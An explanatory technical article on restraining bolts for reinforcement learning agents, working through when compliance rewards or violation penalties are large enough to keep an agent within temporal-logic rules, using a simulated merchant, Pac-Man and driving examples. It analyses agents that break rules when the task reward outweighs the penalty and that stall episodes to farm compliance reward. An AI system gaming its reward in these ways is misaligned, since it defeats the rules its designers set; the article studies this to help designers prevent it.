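# Weighting constraint rewards against task reward in agents fitted with restraining bolts

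## What is a restraining bolt, and how does it change an agent's reward?

A restraining bolt is an add-on for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent earns a task reward for doing its job. The bolt contains one or more rules about how the agent should behave over time. It tracks whether the agent's behaviour so far satisfies them and adds a fixed amount to the task reward accordingly. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique and named it after a *Star Wars* device that restricts what a droid can do. The reinforcement learning version leaves every action open to the agent and changes only the reward. Because the agent learns from the sum of the two rewards, how well it follows the rules depends on the weight of the bolt's reward, meaning its size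 relative to the task reward.

### The agent without a bolt

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the present state and action alone, whatever came before. A policy assigns an action to each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counted for less:

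V = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how fast a reward loses value with delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps away is worth 72.9 now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. At first the agent knows its states and actions but not the probabilities or the rewards, so it has to learn the best policy by acting.

### A rule and its automaton

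The running example comes from *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024). They simulate a travelling merchant that takes ore from rocks and wood from trees and carries both to a market. One rule forbids the merchant from ever extracting wood from a tree.

To state such a rule exactly, De Giacomo and colleagues use linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a record of a run, with one entry per step, and each entry lists the simple facts that are true at that step. To the ordinary "and" and "not", LTLf adds two operators about time: "next", for what holds one step later, and "until", for what holds up to the moment something else does. "Eventually" and "always" follow from "until". The merchant's rule becomes

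□(at_tree → ¬extract)

which reads: always, if the merchant is at a tree, it does not extract. A richer logic, LDLf, also allows regular expressions, which describe patterns over whole sequences of steps. A bolt can use either.

Every formula of this kind has a matching deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace one entry at a time. The trace so far satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state after the latest entry. The merchant's rule needs only two states. The automaton starts in the accepting state and stays there until the merchant extracts while at a tree. It then moves to the rejecting state and never leaves, because good conduct afterwards cannot make "never" true of the run again.

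For a formula with "eventually", such as "deliver a drink at some point", the automaton instead starts in a rejecting state, moves to an accepting one at the first delivery and stays there.

The automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so the automaton for a longer rule can be far too large to draw by hand. A program can build it from the formula, so the person who writes the rule never has to.

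### The bolt and the summed reward

A restraining bolt is written RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩, where each φᵢ is a formula and rᵢ is the reward attached to it. L is the set of possible true-or-false assignments to the fluents, the facts that appear in the formulas. In the original design, the formulas describe desirable behaviour, so each rᵢ is a compliance reward. Neufeld and colleagues later introduced normative restraining bolts, in which the formulas describe violations and carry penalties.

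The agent does not have to perceive the fluents. One of the 2019 examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party, under a rule that everyone gets exactly one of each and no minor gets alcohol. The robot senses positions and objects, but it cannot tell anyone's age or remember who has already had a drink. The bolt has its own sensors for identity, age and items received. It sends the robot only the reward and the current state of each automaton, which fits into a single integer.

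That integer matters more than it may seem to. Picture two merchants on the same square, one of which took wood earlier in the day. From here on they will receive different payments, and the square alone does not show which merchant is which. With the bolt attached, the reward depends on history, and the problem is no longer an MDP. De Giacomo and colleagues repair this by making the automata part of the state. The extended MDP has states of the form (q₁, …, qₘ, s), where s is the environment's state and qᵢ is the present state of the i-th automaton. The environment moves as before, each automaton takes the step that its own table prescribes, and the reward becomes

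R′ = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i whose automaton is now in an accepting state.

Training the agent doesn't require writing out this larger process in full. A simulator computes how the environment changes, while the bolt, a separate process, advances the automata and sends the agent their current states and any rewards due. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm, such as Q-learning or Sarsa, on the extended state and the combined reward.

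In the 2019 version, the automata read only the fluents that hold after the agent has acted. Neufeld and colleagues let the automata read the action too, since norms often forbid an act whatever state it leads to. The merchant's rule is one of these norms, and the run below follows Neufeld and colleagues' convention.

### Four steps of one run

Neufeld and colleagues pay the merchant 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each item it unloads at the market, and they let it extract and move on in the same step. Suppose that the bolt holds the single rule about trees, with a compliance reward of r = 40, and that the merchant makes this short, invented journey:

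| Step | What the merchant does | Automaton after the step | Task reward | Bolt payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the rock, extracts ore | accepting | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | Crosses open ground to the tree | accepting | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | At the tree, extracts wood | rejecting | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | At the market, unloads ore and wood | rejecting | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | | | 300 | 80 | 380 |

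A merchant that walks past the tree collects the compliance reward all four times but has only ore to sell. Its payments are 90, 40, 40 and 140, for a total of 310. With discounting at γ = 0.9, breaking the rule still earns more, about 312 compared with 260 for keeping it. At r = 100, keeping the rule earns more, with an undiscounted total of 550 compared with 500 for breaking it.

By violating the rule at step 3, the merchant loses two compliance rewards, one for that step and one for the next. On a longer journey the merchant would lose many more, because the automaton never returns to its accepting state. Neufeld and colleagues subtract r only once when they value a policy that takes the wood. That is too little for the formula as they write it, so the rule is a stronger deterrent than their sum implies.

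### Paying only at the end

An "always" rule gives a reward on every step of a run that never breaks it, so the total reward grows with the length of the run. To avoid this, the rule can include a fluent, *Done*, which becomes true when an episode reaches its final configuration. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, replaces φ with φ ∧ ◇Done, which means "φ holds, and the episode has finished". The automaton for the new formula cannot accept before the last step, so the bolt gives its reward at most once.

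This changes the rule's weight even if r stays the same. If *Done* becomes true at step 4 of the merchant's journey and r is still 100, the honest merchant earns 150 from its task and a single 100 from the bolt, 250 in all, while the one that takes the wood still earns 300. The same r made honesty the better choice when the bolt gave its reward step by step. Discounting weakens a final reward further as episodes get longer. Seen from the start, a reward of 100 received after a hundred steps is worth about 90 if γ is 0.999, and less than 0.003 if γ is 0.9.

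Delayed reward also slows learning, since the agent may explore for a long time before it receives any reward from the bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add small interim rewards of the form γΦ(q′) − Φ(q), where Φ is higher the closer an automaton state is to acceptance. These terms help the agent find the best policy for the summed reward sooner. They cancel over a run in a way that leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so they cannot make up for an r that is too small.

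### What the equivalence result promises

In the original problem, rewards depend on the history of fluents that the agent cannot see. By the main theorem of the 2019 paper, the agent can solve this problem with ordinary reinforcement learning on the extended MDP, because an optimal policy for the extended MDP yields an optimal policy for the original problem. The proof builds on an earlier result by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, who showed that rewards attached to formulas over traces become ordinary rewards once the state includes the automaton states.

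The new part of the proof removes the fluents. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that the next automaton state follows from the current one and the *next* fluents, and conclude that the current fluents can be dropped. This also requires a condition they don't state, that the current fluents don't help predict the next step once s and q are known. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, another of their examples, the agent sees the paddle and the ball but not which bricks remain, even though the remaining bricks affect where the ball will bounce. The agent's view of that game is therefore not strictly an MDP, though the agent learned the game well enough in practice.

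When the condition holds, the theorem gives a policy that maximises the expected sum of task reward and bolt rewards, but this policy may not obey the rule. For example, if r = 40 and the two journeys are the merchant's only options, the optimal policy of the extended MDP takes the wood.

De Giacomo and colleagues have not been consistent about whether a restraining bolt guarantees compliance. Their 2018 version describes an optimal policy as "guaranteed to satisfy" the formulas, which the merchant's journey shows to be false unless one adds some condition on the size of the rewards. The 2019 paper more carefully aims for an agent that conforms "as much as possible", and its conclusion disclaims any guarantee of hard satisfaction, even after training, because a bolt may demand the impossible: "You can't teach pigs to fly". That is true, but the merchant could easily have walked past the tree.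 It takes the wood because doing so earns more reward, a possibility the conclusion does not discuss. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, verifying that a learned policy keeps the rule requires modeling how the agent's actions affect the fluents and then applying a formal method such as model checking.

### How large De Giacomo and colleagues made the reward

De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) say very little about how to choose rᵢ. They write that the bolt "only needs to know the order of magnitude" of the agent's original rewards to set a suitable scaling factor for its own rewards. In a footnote, they acknowledge that finding the right factor is an important issue in reinforcement learning, but place it outside the scope of the paper. The short version published the following year, *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), omits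 both remarks.

The loose requirement suits the design, in which whoever builds the bolt is supposed to treat the agent as a black box. But it isn't enough to determine how large the compliance reward should be, because rewards of 40 and 100 are both of roughly the same order as the merchant's task rewards and lead to opposite behaviour. On a more generous reading, the bolt's rewards should be about an order of magnitude larger than the task's. A reward of 1,000 would certainly make the merchant comply on this journey, but it might not if one theft made hundreds of sales possible and the bolt gave its reward only at the end.

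The 2019 paper reports the learning settings for its experiments (Sarsa with γ = 0.999 and an exploration rate of 0.2) but no reward sizes, and the 2018 version gives only "a high positive reward" for satisfying the formula. Some figures exist for a follow-up project, *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020), in which the automaton comes from recorded traces of an expert agent instead of a formula written by a human. The project's experiment page, WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, lists the task rewards. In Sapientino, where a robot visits coloured cells in a set order, and in a game modelled on Minecraft, the agent loses 1 for an illegal move and 0.01 for every step. In Breakout, it gains an unspecified positive amount per brick. The page does not give the bolt's own reward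 for any of the three. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), a later paper on computing such rewards by algorithm, describes the original bolts as relying on "manually selected rewards".

The agents in the 2019 experiments did learn to follow their rules, often within minutes. The robot at the party served two people correctly after about one minute of simulation. But the agents had little to gain from breaking the rules in these tasks. In Breakout, the rule is to clear the columns from left to right, and the bricks give the same reward in any order. The training procedure also discouraged violations, because De Giacomo and colleagues ended an episode as soon as an automaton reached a state from which the agent could no longer satisfy any formula. The agent then lost any task reward it might have earned afterwards. On the merchant's journey, that cut-off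 alone would be enough to make obedience the better choice. A merchant whose run stops at the tree earns 100 from its task, while one that walks past earns 150, not counting any reward from the bolt.

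## When does a large task reward make breaking the rule the best policy?

An agent with a restraining bolt does best by breaking the rule when the violation adds more to its task reward than the bolt subtracts. In the simplest case, the bolt has a single rule and subtracts a penalty of w each time the agent breaks it.

### Task gain against extra violations

Let V(π) be the task value of a policy π, which is its value without the bolt's payments. Let N(π) be its discounted violation count: the expected number of violations, each multiplied by γ to the power of the step at which it occurs. Every violation costs w, so the agent's total is

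V(π) − w·N(π).

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which concerns agents that must keep some cost under a limit, uses the same identity, with λ in place of w. If the bolt holds several rules, each has its own weight and count, and the agent subtracts all the weighted counts.

Now compare a policy v with a more compliant policy c. Policy v has the higher total exactly when

V(v) − V(c) > w·(N(v) − N(c)).

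The left side is the extra task reward v earns, and the right side is the bolt's penalty for v's extra violations. Penalties for violations that both policies commit cancel out. For example, if the only road to the market runs through a forbidden area, every merchant incurs the penalty for entering it, so that penalty doesn't affect which policy is best.

To find the threshold weight, let c be the best-paid policy among those with the smallest possible violation count. For each policy v that violates more, divide its gain over c by its extra violations. The threshold is the largest of these ratios:

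w* = max over v of (V(v) − V(c)) / (N(v) − N(c)).

Above w*, every optimal policy is as compliant as the environment allows. Below it, some policy with more violations earns more than c. At w*, a policy with more violations ties with c, so the agent may learn either behaviour. The algorithm in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* makes the same comparison and adds a small margin to exclude ties.

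Each policy has to be compared with the most compliant policy, not just with a more compliant one. Suppose that three policies have violation counts of 0, 1 and 2 and task values of 0, 2 and 10. Any weight above 5 is enough for full compliance, because the policy with two violations gains only 10/2 = 5 per violation over the policy with none, even though going from one violation to two gains 8.

The task's point values don't reveal the threshold either. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained agents to play Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts, which are worth 200 points each. One agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that estimates the value of each action with a neural network. Without the rule, it ate about 3.7 ghosts a game and scored 1,490. With the rule, it ate fewer than 0.01 and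 scored 869, a loss of about 168 points per ghost spared. The penalty used for this result was much larger, at 1,637. The search that chose it was not looking for the smallest adequate penalty, so it may be far higher than necessary. But 168 is only an average over all the ghosts, and the threshold depends on the policy that gains the most points per violation. If a policy gains five points by accepting a 1% chance of eating a ghost, its ratio of points gained to expected violations is 500.

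The inequality also gives the rate of violations that the agent should accept under any given weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a test of this kind on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, one of them for a racing game. Under seven of the nine, a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns more than leaving the car parked. The test then finds the crash rate above which parking becomes the better choice. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving beats parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. These functions reward progress and typically penalize collisions, but the penalty is far too small relative to the reward.

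### A forbidden short cut

Suppose a merchant can deliver goods worth 100 by either of two routes. The short cut crosses a forbidden field at step 2 and reaches the market at step 4, while the lawful road reaches it at step 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and steps counted from 0, the delivery is worth 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.61 by the short cut and 100 × 0.9⁸ = 43.05 by the road, a difference of 22.56. The penalty w for crossing the field falls at step 2, so its discounted value is 0.9²w = 0.81w. The merchant keeps to the road only if 0.81w exceeds 22.56, which requires w to be greater than 27.86.

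That is only slightly more than a quarter of the value of the goods. The merchant sells them either way, and breaking the rule only lets him sell them four steps sooner.

Each row of the next table makes one change to this example.

| Change | Task gain | Extra violation count | Threshold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.56 | 0.81 | 27.86 |
| The goods are worth 1,000 | 225.6 | 0.81 | 278.6 |
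| Crossing the field breaks the rule only one time in ten | 22.56 | 0.081 | 278.6 |
| The bolt records the violation at step 20 | 22.56 | 0.122 | 185.6 |
| Everything happens 30 steps later | 0.96 | 0.034 | 27.86 |
| γ is 0.999 | 0.398 | 0.998 | 0.40 |

Making the task reward ten times larger has the same effect on the threshold as making the risk of a violation ten times smaller. This risk matters for rules against accidents, such as "do not trample the crops", which the merchant might break on only some crossings. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the merchant from taking the risk, even though most crossings will incur no penalty.

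### When the bolt records a violation late

If the whole journey begins 30 steps later, the gain from the short cut shrinks to 0.96, but the penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the threshold stays at 27.86. A violation far in the future is therefore no more attractive than an immediate one. A delay between the violation and its recording does raise the threshold, because the agent then discounts the penalty more heavily than the gain.

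Deadlines produce such delays. In one of the experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant has to reach the market before sundown. It can make this impossible early in the day by choosing a longer route with more to collect, but the automaton records the violation only at sundown. In the short-cut example, moving the recording from step 2 to step 20 multiplies the threshold by 1/0.9¹⁸, or about 6.7. This assumes the episode is still running at step 20. If it instead ends when the merchant reaches the market, the agent never receives the penalty, and no weight can deter the violation.

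*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reports the same dependence for controllers that have to keep a system out of failure states. A system may pass the point of no return well before it fails, like a car that can no longer brake in time. The penalty the theorem calls for contains the factor 1/γᵀ, where T is the longest possible time from that point to the failure. When failure is slow, this penalty is therefore much larger for short-sighted agents. For T = 100, the factor is about 2.7 at γ = 0.99 but about 38,000 at γ = 0.9.

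With γ = 0.999, by contrast, the delay in the merchant's case hardly matters, because recording the violation at step 20 raises the threshold only from 0.399 to 0.406. Both thresholds are tiny because a merchant this patient gains little by arriving four steps sooner.

A bolt could compensate for a delay of d steps by applying a penalty of w/γᵈ instead of w, but its automaton would then have to count the steps since the act. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) instead proposes that the agent keep a separate estimate of future violations and consult it before the task reward. For runs of limited length, the paper recommends setting γ = 1 in that estimate so that distant violations count in full. An ordinary restraining bolt can't do this because it adds its penalties to the task reward, and one discount factor applies to the sum.

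### Once, at every step, or at every violation

The calculations so far assume that the agent loses w once for each violation. Whether a bolt works this way depends on what happens to the automaton after a violation.

A formula for a violation has the form "eventually, the merchant is in a dangerous area", so its automaton stays in an accepting state after the first violation. A bolt that applies a penalty w whenever the automaton is in an accepting state will therefore apply it at every remaining step. In an endless run, these penalties total w/(1 − γ) when discounted to the moment of the violation. At γ = 0.9 the total is 10w, which lowers the threshold for the short cut from 27.86 to 2.79. If the episode ends at the market, the penalty applies only at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the threshold is 10.28. The same w therefore deters a violation early in a long run much more strongly than one near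 the end.

Alternatively, the bolt can apply the penalty w only on the step when the automaton first enters the accepting state. The total penalty then no longer depends on the length of the run, but this scheme has the same defect as applying w at every step, because violations after the first add nothing to the total.

Neufeld and colleagues ran into this problem with a merchant under two rules. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for entering one, and must give up its goods if bandits attack it there, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. The simulation forces the merchant through one dangerous area and then lets it choose whether to enter another, where there is more to collect. Unless the automaton were changed, the merchant would incur the same penalty for entering dangerous areas whichever route it chose. N(v) − N(c) in the inequality is therefore zero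 for that rule, so any gain would make the dangerous route better, and raising the penalty from 5 to 5,000 would make no difference.

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* solves this by building automaton resets into the extended MDP. When the automaton reaches an accepting state, the bolt applies the penalty and returns the automaton to its initial state so that it can detect the next violation. With this reset, entering the second area incurs another penalty of 5, and the merchant in the experiment stayed out of it. Some rules instead require the agent to maintain a condition until a deadline, such as keeping a lamp lit until sunrise. For these, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation, so the bolt applies the penalty again at every step on which the lamp is out and stops when the agent relights it. With both kinds of reset, N includes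 every violation, as the threshold formula requires.

Whether the penalty applies once or repeatedly matters most when the gain from breaking a rule also repeats. Suppose the merchant finds a forbidden grove where it can take wood worth 10 at every step indefinitely. At γ = 0.9, this wood has a discounted value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so a single penalty must exceed 100 to keep the merchant out. With a reset, the penalty applies to each load of wood separately, and any penalty above 10 is enough.

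A reset does not help if one violation brings a lasting advantage. A merchant that steals a cart once, and afterwards earns an extra 10 at every step by honest trade, has committed only one violation. The penalty for the theft has to exceed 100 with or without a reset. In the worst case, a violation lifts the task reward from its lowest possible value to its highest at every step from then on, and the gain reaches

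(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

For task rewards between 0 and 100, this comes to 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and to 100,000 at γ = 0.999, the discount factor that De Giacomo and colleagues used in their experiments. A higher γ therefore makes a short cut hardly worth taking but makes a stolen cart far more valuable.

Penalizing the merchant at every step after the theft would deter it from stealing the cart, because the penalties would recur as long as the profits do. In an endless run, a w just above 10 would be enough. But under that schedule the merchant could steal a second cart without any further penalty. A designer who expects both repeated violations and lasting advantages could keep the reset and set a large single penalty, or write a separate rule against keeping stolen goods, which the merchant would keep breaking until it returned the cart.

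Ending the run at the first violation removes the lasting advantage. The main theorem of Massiani and colleagues assumes that the system stops when it fails. They note that the result extends to agents that keep collecting reward after a failure, but only if the penalty is higher.

### Keeping the bolt when the task reward changes

Suppose the designer sets the penalty for the short cut at 30, above the threshold of 27.86, and the market later pays 1,000 for the same goods. Every policy's task value rises tenfold, the violation counts stay the same, and the threshold becomes 278.6. The merchant's best policy is now to cross the field, although the rule, the automaton and the penalty have not changed. To preserve the old behaviour, the designer has to multiply the penalty by ten as well.

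Much smaller changes can have the same effect. Suppose that delivering the goods still earns 100, but the task reward now subtracts 1 for each step until delivery, a common way to train agents to finish quickly. The lawful road takes four more steps than the short cut, so this change lowers its discounted return by 2.03 more than the short cut's. The threshold rises from 27.86 to 30.36, so a penalty of 30 is no longer enough.

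Where the task reward has no known upper limit, no fixed penalty is guaranteed to deter violations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* gives this as the main reason for not subtracting penalties for violations from the reward. In one of its examples, a self-driving taxi has an expected reward of 100 for stopping illegally beside a customer, and 60 for driving on to a nearby parking space at the speed limit. A penalty subtracted from the reward for the illegal stop would have to exceed 40 to make driving on the better choice. If task rewards tripled at busy times, it would have to exceed 120.

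A weight may also fail to carry over when the task rewards stay the same and only the surroundings change. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* reports computed weights for the rule against dangerous areas in two versions of the merchant's world. In the first, the merchant can wander freely but must also reach the market before sunset, and the rule needs a weight of 57.5. In the second, the rule needs only 2.9. There the simulation keeps the merchant moving towards the market, and the bolt also requires it to give up its goods when attacked, with a weight of 67.7 on that duty. The rule probably needs less weight because a merchant that must either give up its goods or take a penalty of 67.7 already has little to gain from entering a dangerous area. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reports more generally that penalty methods often need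 coefficients that are large or specific to the problem.

Massiani and colleagues proved that in their setting every penalty above the threshold leaves the optimal policies both safe and as good at the task as safety allows, so in theory making the penalty enormous does no harm. However, they also warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration, in which case the agent may never find those policies.

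*NormGym* (2026) gives an example of learned policies that are far from optimal. Its DQN agents received a reward of 10 for each advance towards a goal, and lost 20 for breaking a norm they had not been told and 5 for a collision. Without the two penalties, the agents completed the task in 98 to 100% of tests on a layout they had trained on, but respected the norm while doing so in only 7 to 9%. With the penalties, they completed the task in only 11 to 16% of tests, and did so while respecting the norm in 8 to 13%. The result shows that penalties can ruin an agent's performance at its task while producing very little compliance, but not that 20 was the wrong size, because the agents had to work out the norm for themselves and the experiment switched both penalties on together.

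## Is it better to reward compliance or to punish violation?

Most of the thresholds so far are for penalties, but the original bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards the agent on every step while the rule holds. If all episodes were equally long, the choice would hardly matter, because losing a reward of 40 and receiving a penalty of 40 make the same difference between two policies. Neufeld and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice matters a great deal when the agent can influence an episode's length.

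### Rewards from a rule that does not apply

Many rules are conditional. In Robohub's plain-language article *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example that vehicles must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a car satisfies this rule on every stretch of empty road. If compliance is rewarded, the car receives a reward at each of those steps and accumulates more the longer it stays on the road.

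The same holds for any rule of the form □(β → α), where β is the condition that triggers the duty α. As long as β stays false, the automaton remains in an accepting state and the agent keeps receiving reward from the bolt. Neufeld and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where agents prolonged their runs to collect more reward and got stuck in cycles. They later called this "procrastination".

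### The merchant's three choices

Their worked example starts with the merchant in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits. It can end the attack by fighting, and then passes a rock and a tree on its way to the market. It can also try to escape, which always fails. As before, the task pays 50 for each resource extracted and 100 for each one unloaded at the market, and the bolt's only rule forbids taking wood. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

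- Obey: fight, extract ore at step 2 and sell it at step 10.
- Ignore the rule: do the same, but also extract wood at step 4 and sell both.
- Stall: keep trying to escape until the damage reaches its maximum after 15 attempts, which ends the run and costs 50.

The table gives the discounted value of each policy at γ = 0.9. In the third column, the agent loses one compliance reward for the violation, as in Neufeld and colleagues' work. In the fourth, it loses that reward and all later ones.

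| Policy | Task reward | Compliance rewards, one lost | Compliance rewards, all later ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.37 | 6.51r | 6.51r |
| Ignore the rule | 143.04 | 5.86r | 3.44r |
| Stall | −10.29 | 7.94r | 7.94r |

On their count, obeying beats ignoring the rule when

r > 50 + 100γ⁶,

which is 103.14 at γ = 0.9. Obeying beats stalling when

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)),

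which is 59.99. No r meets both conditions. At r = 80, for example, obeying is worth 596, taking the wood 612 and stalling 625.

A more short-sighted merchant would be easier to control. At γ = 0.8 the two limits are 76.2 and 123.3, so a reward of 100 makes obedience the best of the three options. Neufeld and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that the designer may already have tuned γ to help the agent learn its main task.

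### How much reward does a violation forfeit?

The lower limit of 103.14 depends on the single deduction, which is too small for a rule whose automaton never returns to its accepting state. Under such a rule, the merchant loses its rewards from step 4 to step 9. Taking the wood still adds 67.67 to the discounted task reward, but it loses 3.07r instead of 0.66r, so obeying is better than taking the wood at any r above 22.0. The upper limit is still 60.0, because it comes from comparing two policies, neither of which breaks the rule. A reward of 40 would make obeying the best of the three policies.

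Resetting the automaton after a violation would justify the single deduction, but Neufeld and colleagues introduce resets only later in the paper, for bolts that punish.

Their conclusion fares better than their arithmetic, because the merchant has a fourth option. If it can see how much damage it has taken, it can make 14 failed escapes, fight on the next step and then go to market without touching the tree. Each step of delay postpones the 75.37 it earns from trade but adds a compliance reward to the run. Delay pays when a reward of r on every step forever, worth r/(1 − γ), exceeds the value of setting off now:

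10r > 75.37 + 6.51r,

or r above 21.6. Keeping the merchant from the wood takes an r above 22.0. At γ = 0.9, then, no compliance reward makes it both obey and set off at once, though the limits miss each other only narrowly. Above 22.0 the best policy is to dawdle for 14 steps and then do everything properly, which is a milder failure than abandoning the trip. At γ = 0.8 any r between 20.7 and 79.6 produces prompt obedience.

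If the merchant can't see its damage, it can't time its exit, so the wider window from 22.0 to 60.0 applies. A small change to the map closes even this window. If the tree is at step 9, just before the market, taking the wood forfeits only one compliance reward however one counts. Obedience then requires r above 50 + 100γ = 140, while stalling still beats obedience when r is above 60. Robohub's general claim is that in some scenarios the agent ignores the norm or procrastinates whatever the reward. That claim is right, but the numbers in the published example don't establish it.

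### A bonus for staying in the run

A compliance reward of r per step is equivalent to two simpler payments: r on every step regardless of behaviour, and a deduction of r on every step the automaton spends in a rejecting state. Over a run of T steps the unconditional part is worth

r(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If T is the same for every policy, this amount cancels out of every comparison and only the penalty is left. If the agent can change T, this amount becomes a bonus for prolonging the run, and raising r to deter violations also raises the bonus.

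The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and is rewarded according to how closely each step resembles the expert's behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses a common form of this reward that is never negative. In its example, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while the learner can also step back from the second state to the first. Stepping back earns almost nothing, but it lets the learner repeat the rewarded first step. With the paper's reward values, the expert's route has the higher return only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.73. At the usual 0.99, the learner does better by looping.

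*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this happening in training. In all its environments, agents with only positive rewards failed to learn the task and ran every episode to its time limit. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) illustrates the case where the sign makes no difference. It describes its choice of positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length as arbitrary, but uses negative rewards for a landing task, where ending the episode generally meant success.

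The experiments of De Giacomo and colleagues could hardly have exposed the problem. They ended each episode as soon as the agent satisfied the formula or could no longer satisfy it, so the agent could not keep collecting rewards afterwards. Their formulas mostly described a goal to achieve, such as visiting coloured cells in order. A rule that only prohibits something is already satisfied on the first step, so the same procedure would end its episodes immediately.

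### Removing the incentive to stall

One remedy is the final reward described earlier, in which the bolt gives r only if the rule still holds when the episode ends. Suppose the bolt gives this reward on the last step for which the merchant formulas include a compliance reward. For the obedient merchant that is step 9, so the reward is worth 0.387r at the start. The merchant that takes the wood doesn't receive it, so obeying gives the higher return when 0.387r exceeds 67.67, or r is above 174.7. Stalling until the run ends also keeps the rule unbroken, but it delays the reward to step 14, where it is worth 0.229r. A larger r therefore makes stalling less attractive relative to obedience, and r has no upper limit.

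This depends on the merchant having no quick way to end the run lawfully. If it could do so at step 3, without trading, it would collect the final reward six steps sooner and would prefer that to an honest trip at any r above about 221. The designer could prevent this by making the reward depend on reaching the market.

A related repair is to make the end of the episode neutral. Kostrikov and colleagues note that standard methods implicitly assign a reward of zero to everything after the end, and they have the agent learn a reward for that period instead. A bolt could similarly add a lump sum of γr/(1 − γ) at the end of any run that kept the rule, as if the compliance rewards continued forever. Obeying and stalling would then both earn 10r in total, and any r above 10.3 would make the merchant obey without delay. This may be unstable in practice, since Kostrikov and colleagues found the lump-sum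 calculation much less stable in their imitation-learning experiments than learning the later rewards step by step.

Neufeld and colleagues' remedy is to drop the compliance reward and punish the violation instead. With a penalty of w for taking wood, obeying is worth 75.37, ignoring the rule is worth 143.04 − 0.656w, and stalling is worth −10.29. The merchant obeys when w exceeds 103.14. This is the same figure they had derived for the compliance reward, but here it is correct because the penalty applies once. Stalling earns nothing from the bolt, so the designer can make w as large as they like without making stalling attractive.

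Neufeld and colleagues repeated the argument in their 2026 paper on Pac-Man. They say that a method by Xiao, Li and Wang, which trains neural-network agents to follow a temporal-logic rule by rewarding compliance, is vulnerable to procrastination. They report no test of that method, and whether it is vulnerable would depend on whether its agents can extend their episodes.

### Obligation as a sanction

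A normative restraining bolt needs a formula for each violation. A designer who already has the compliance formula can simply negate it. The negation of □(at_tree → ¬extract) is

◇(at_tree ∧ extract),

meaning that at some point the merchant extracts while at a tree. A merchant that never comes near a tree cannot make this true, so the untriggered rule has no effect on its reward.

The design follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in the 1950s to define obligation in terms of sanctions. *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* gives his definition as

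O p = N(¬p → s),

which reads: p is obligatory if, necessarily, the failure of p brings about the sanction s. Anderson was building on Herbert Bohnert, who had suggested that the command "do a" is short for "either you will do a or else s". Stig Kanger proposed a similar reduction, in a work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* dates to 1957, with a typescript in circulation from 1950.

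The reduction suits a restraining bolt because an LTLf formula can only describe what happens in a run, not what ought to happen. Anderson's definition replaces the "ought" with a fact about what follows from a failure, which a formula can describe. But his definition doesn't give the size of the sanction s, which a bolt has to set as a number.

### Exceptions as offsetting rewards

Permissions can override prohibitions. Suppose the merchant is forbidden to take wood, except when it is carrying none. Neufeld and colleagues attach a penalty of 100 to the formula ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) and a reward of 100 to ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood). When the merchant takes its first load, both formulas become true on the same step, so the penalty and reward cancel, leaving the ordinary task reward. A second load triggers only the penalty. In the experiment, the merchant took wood exactly once.

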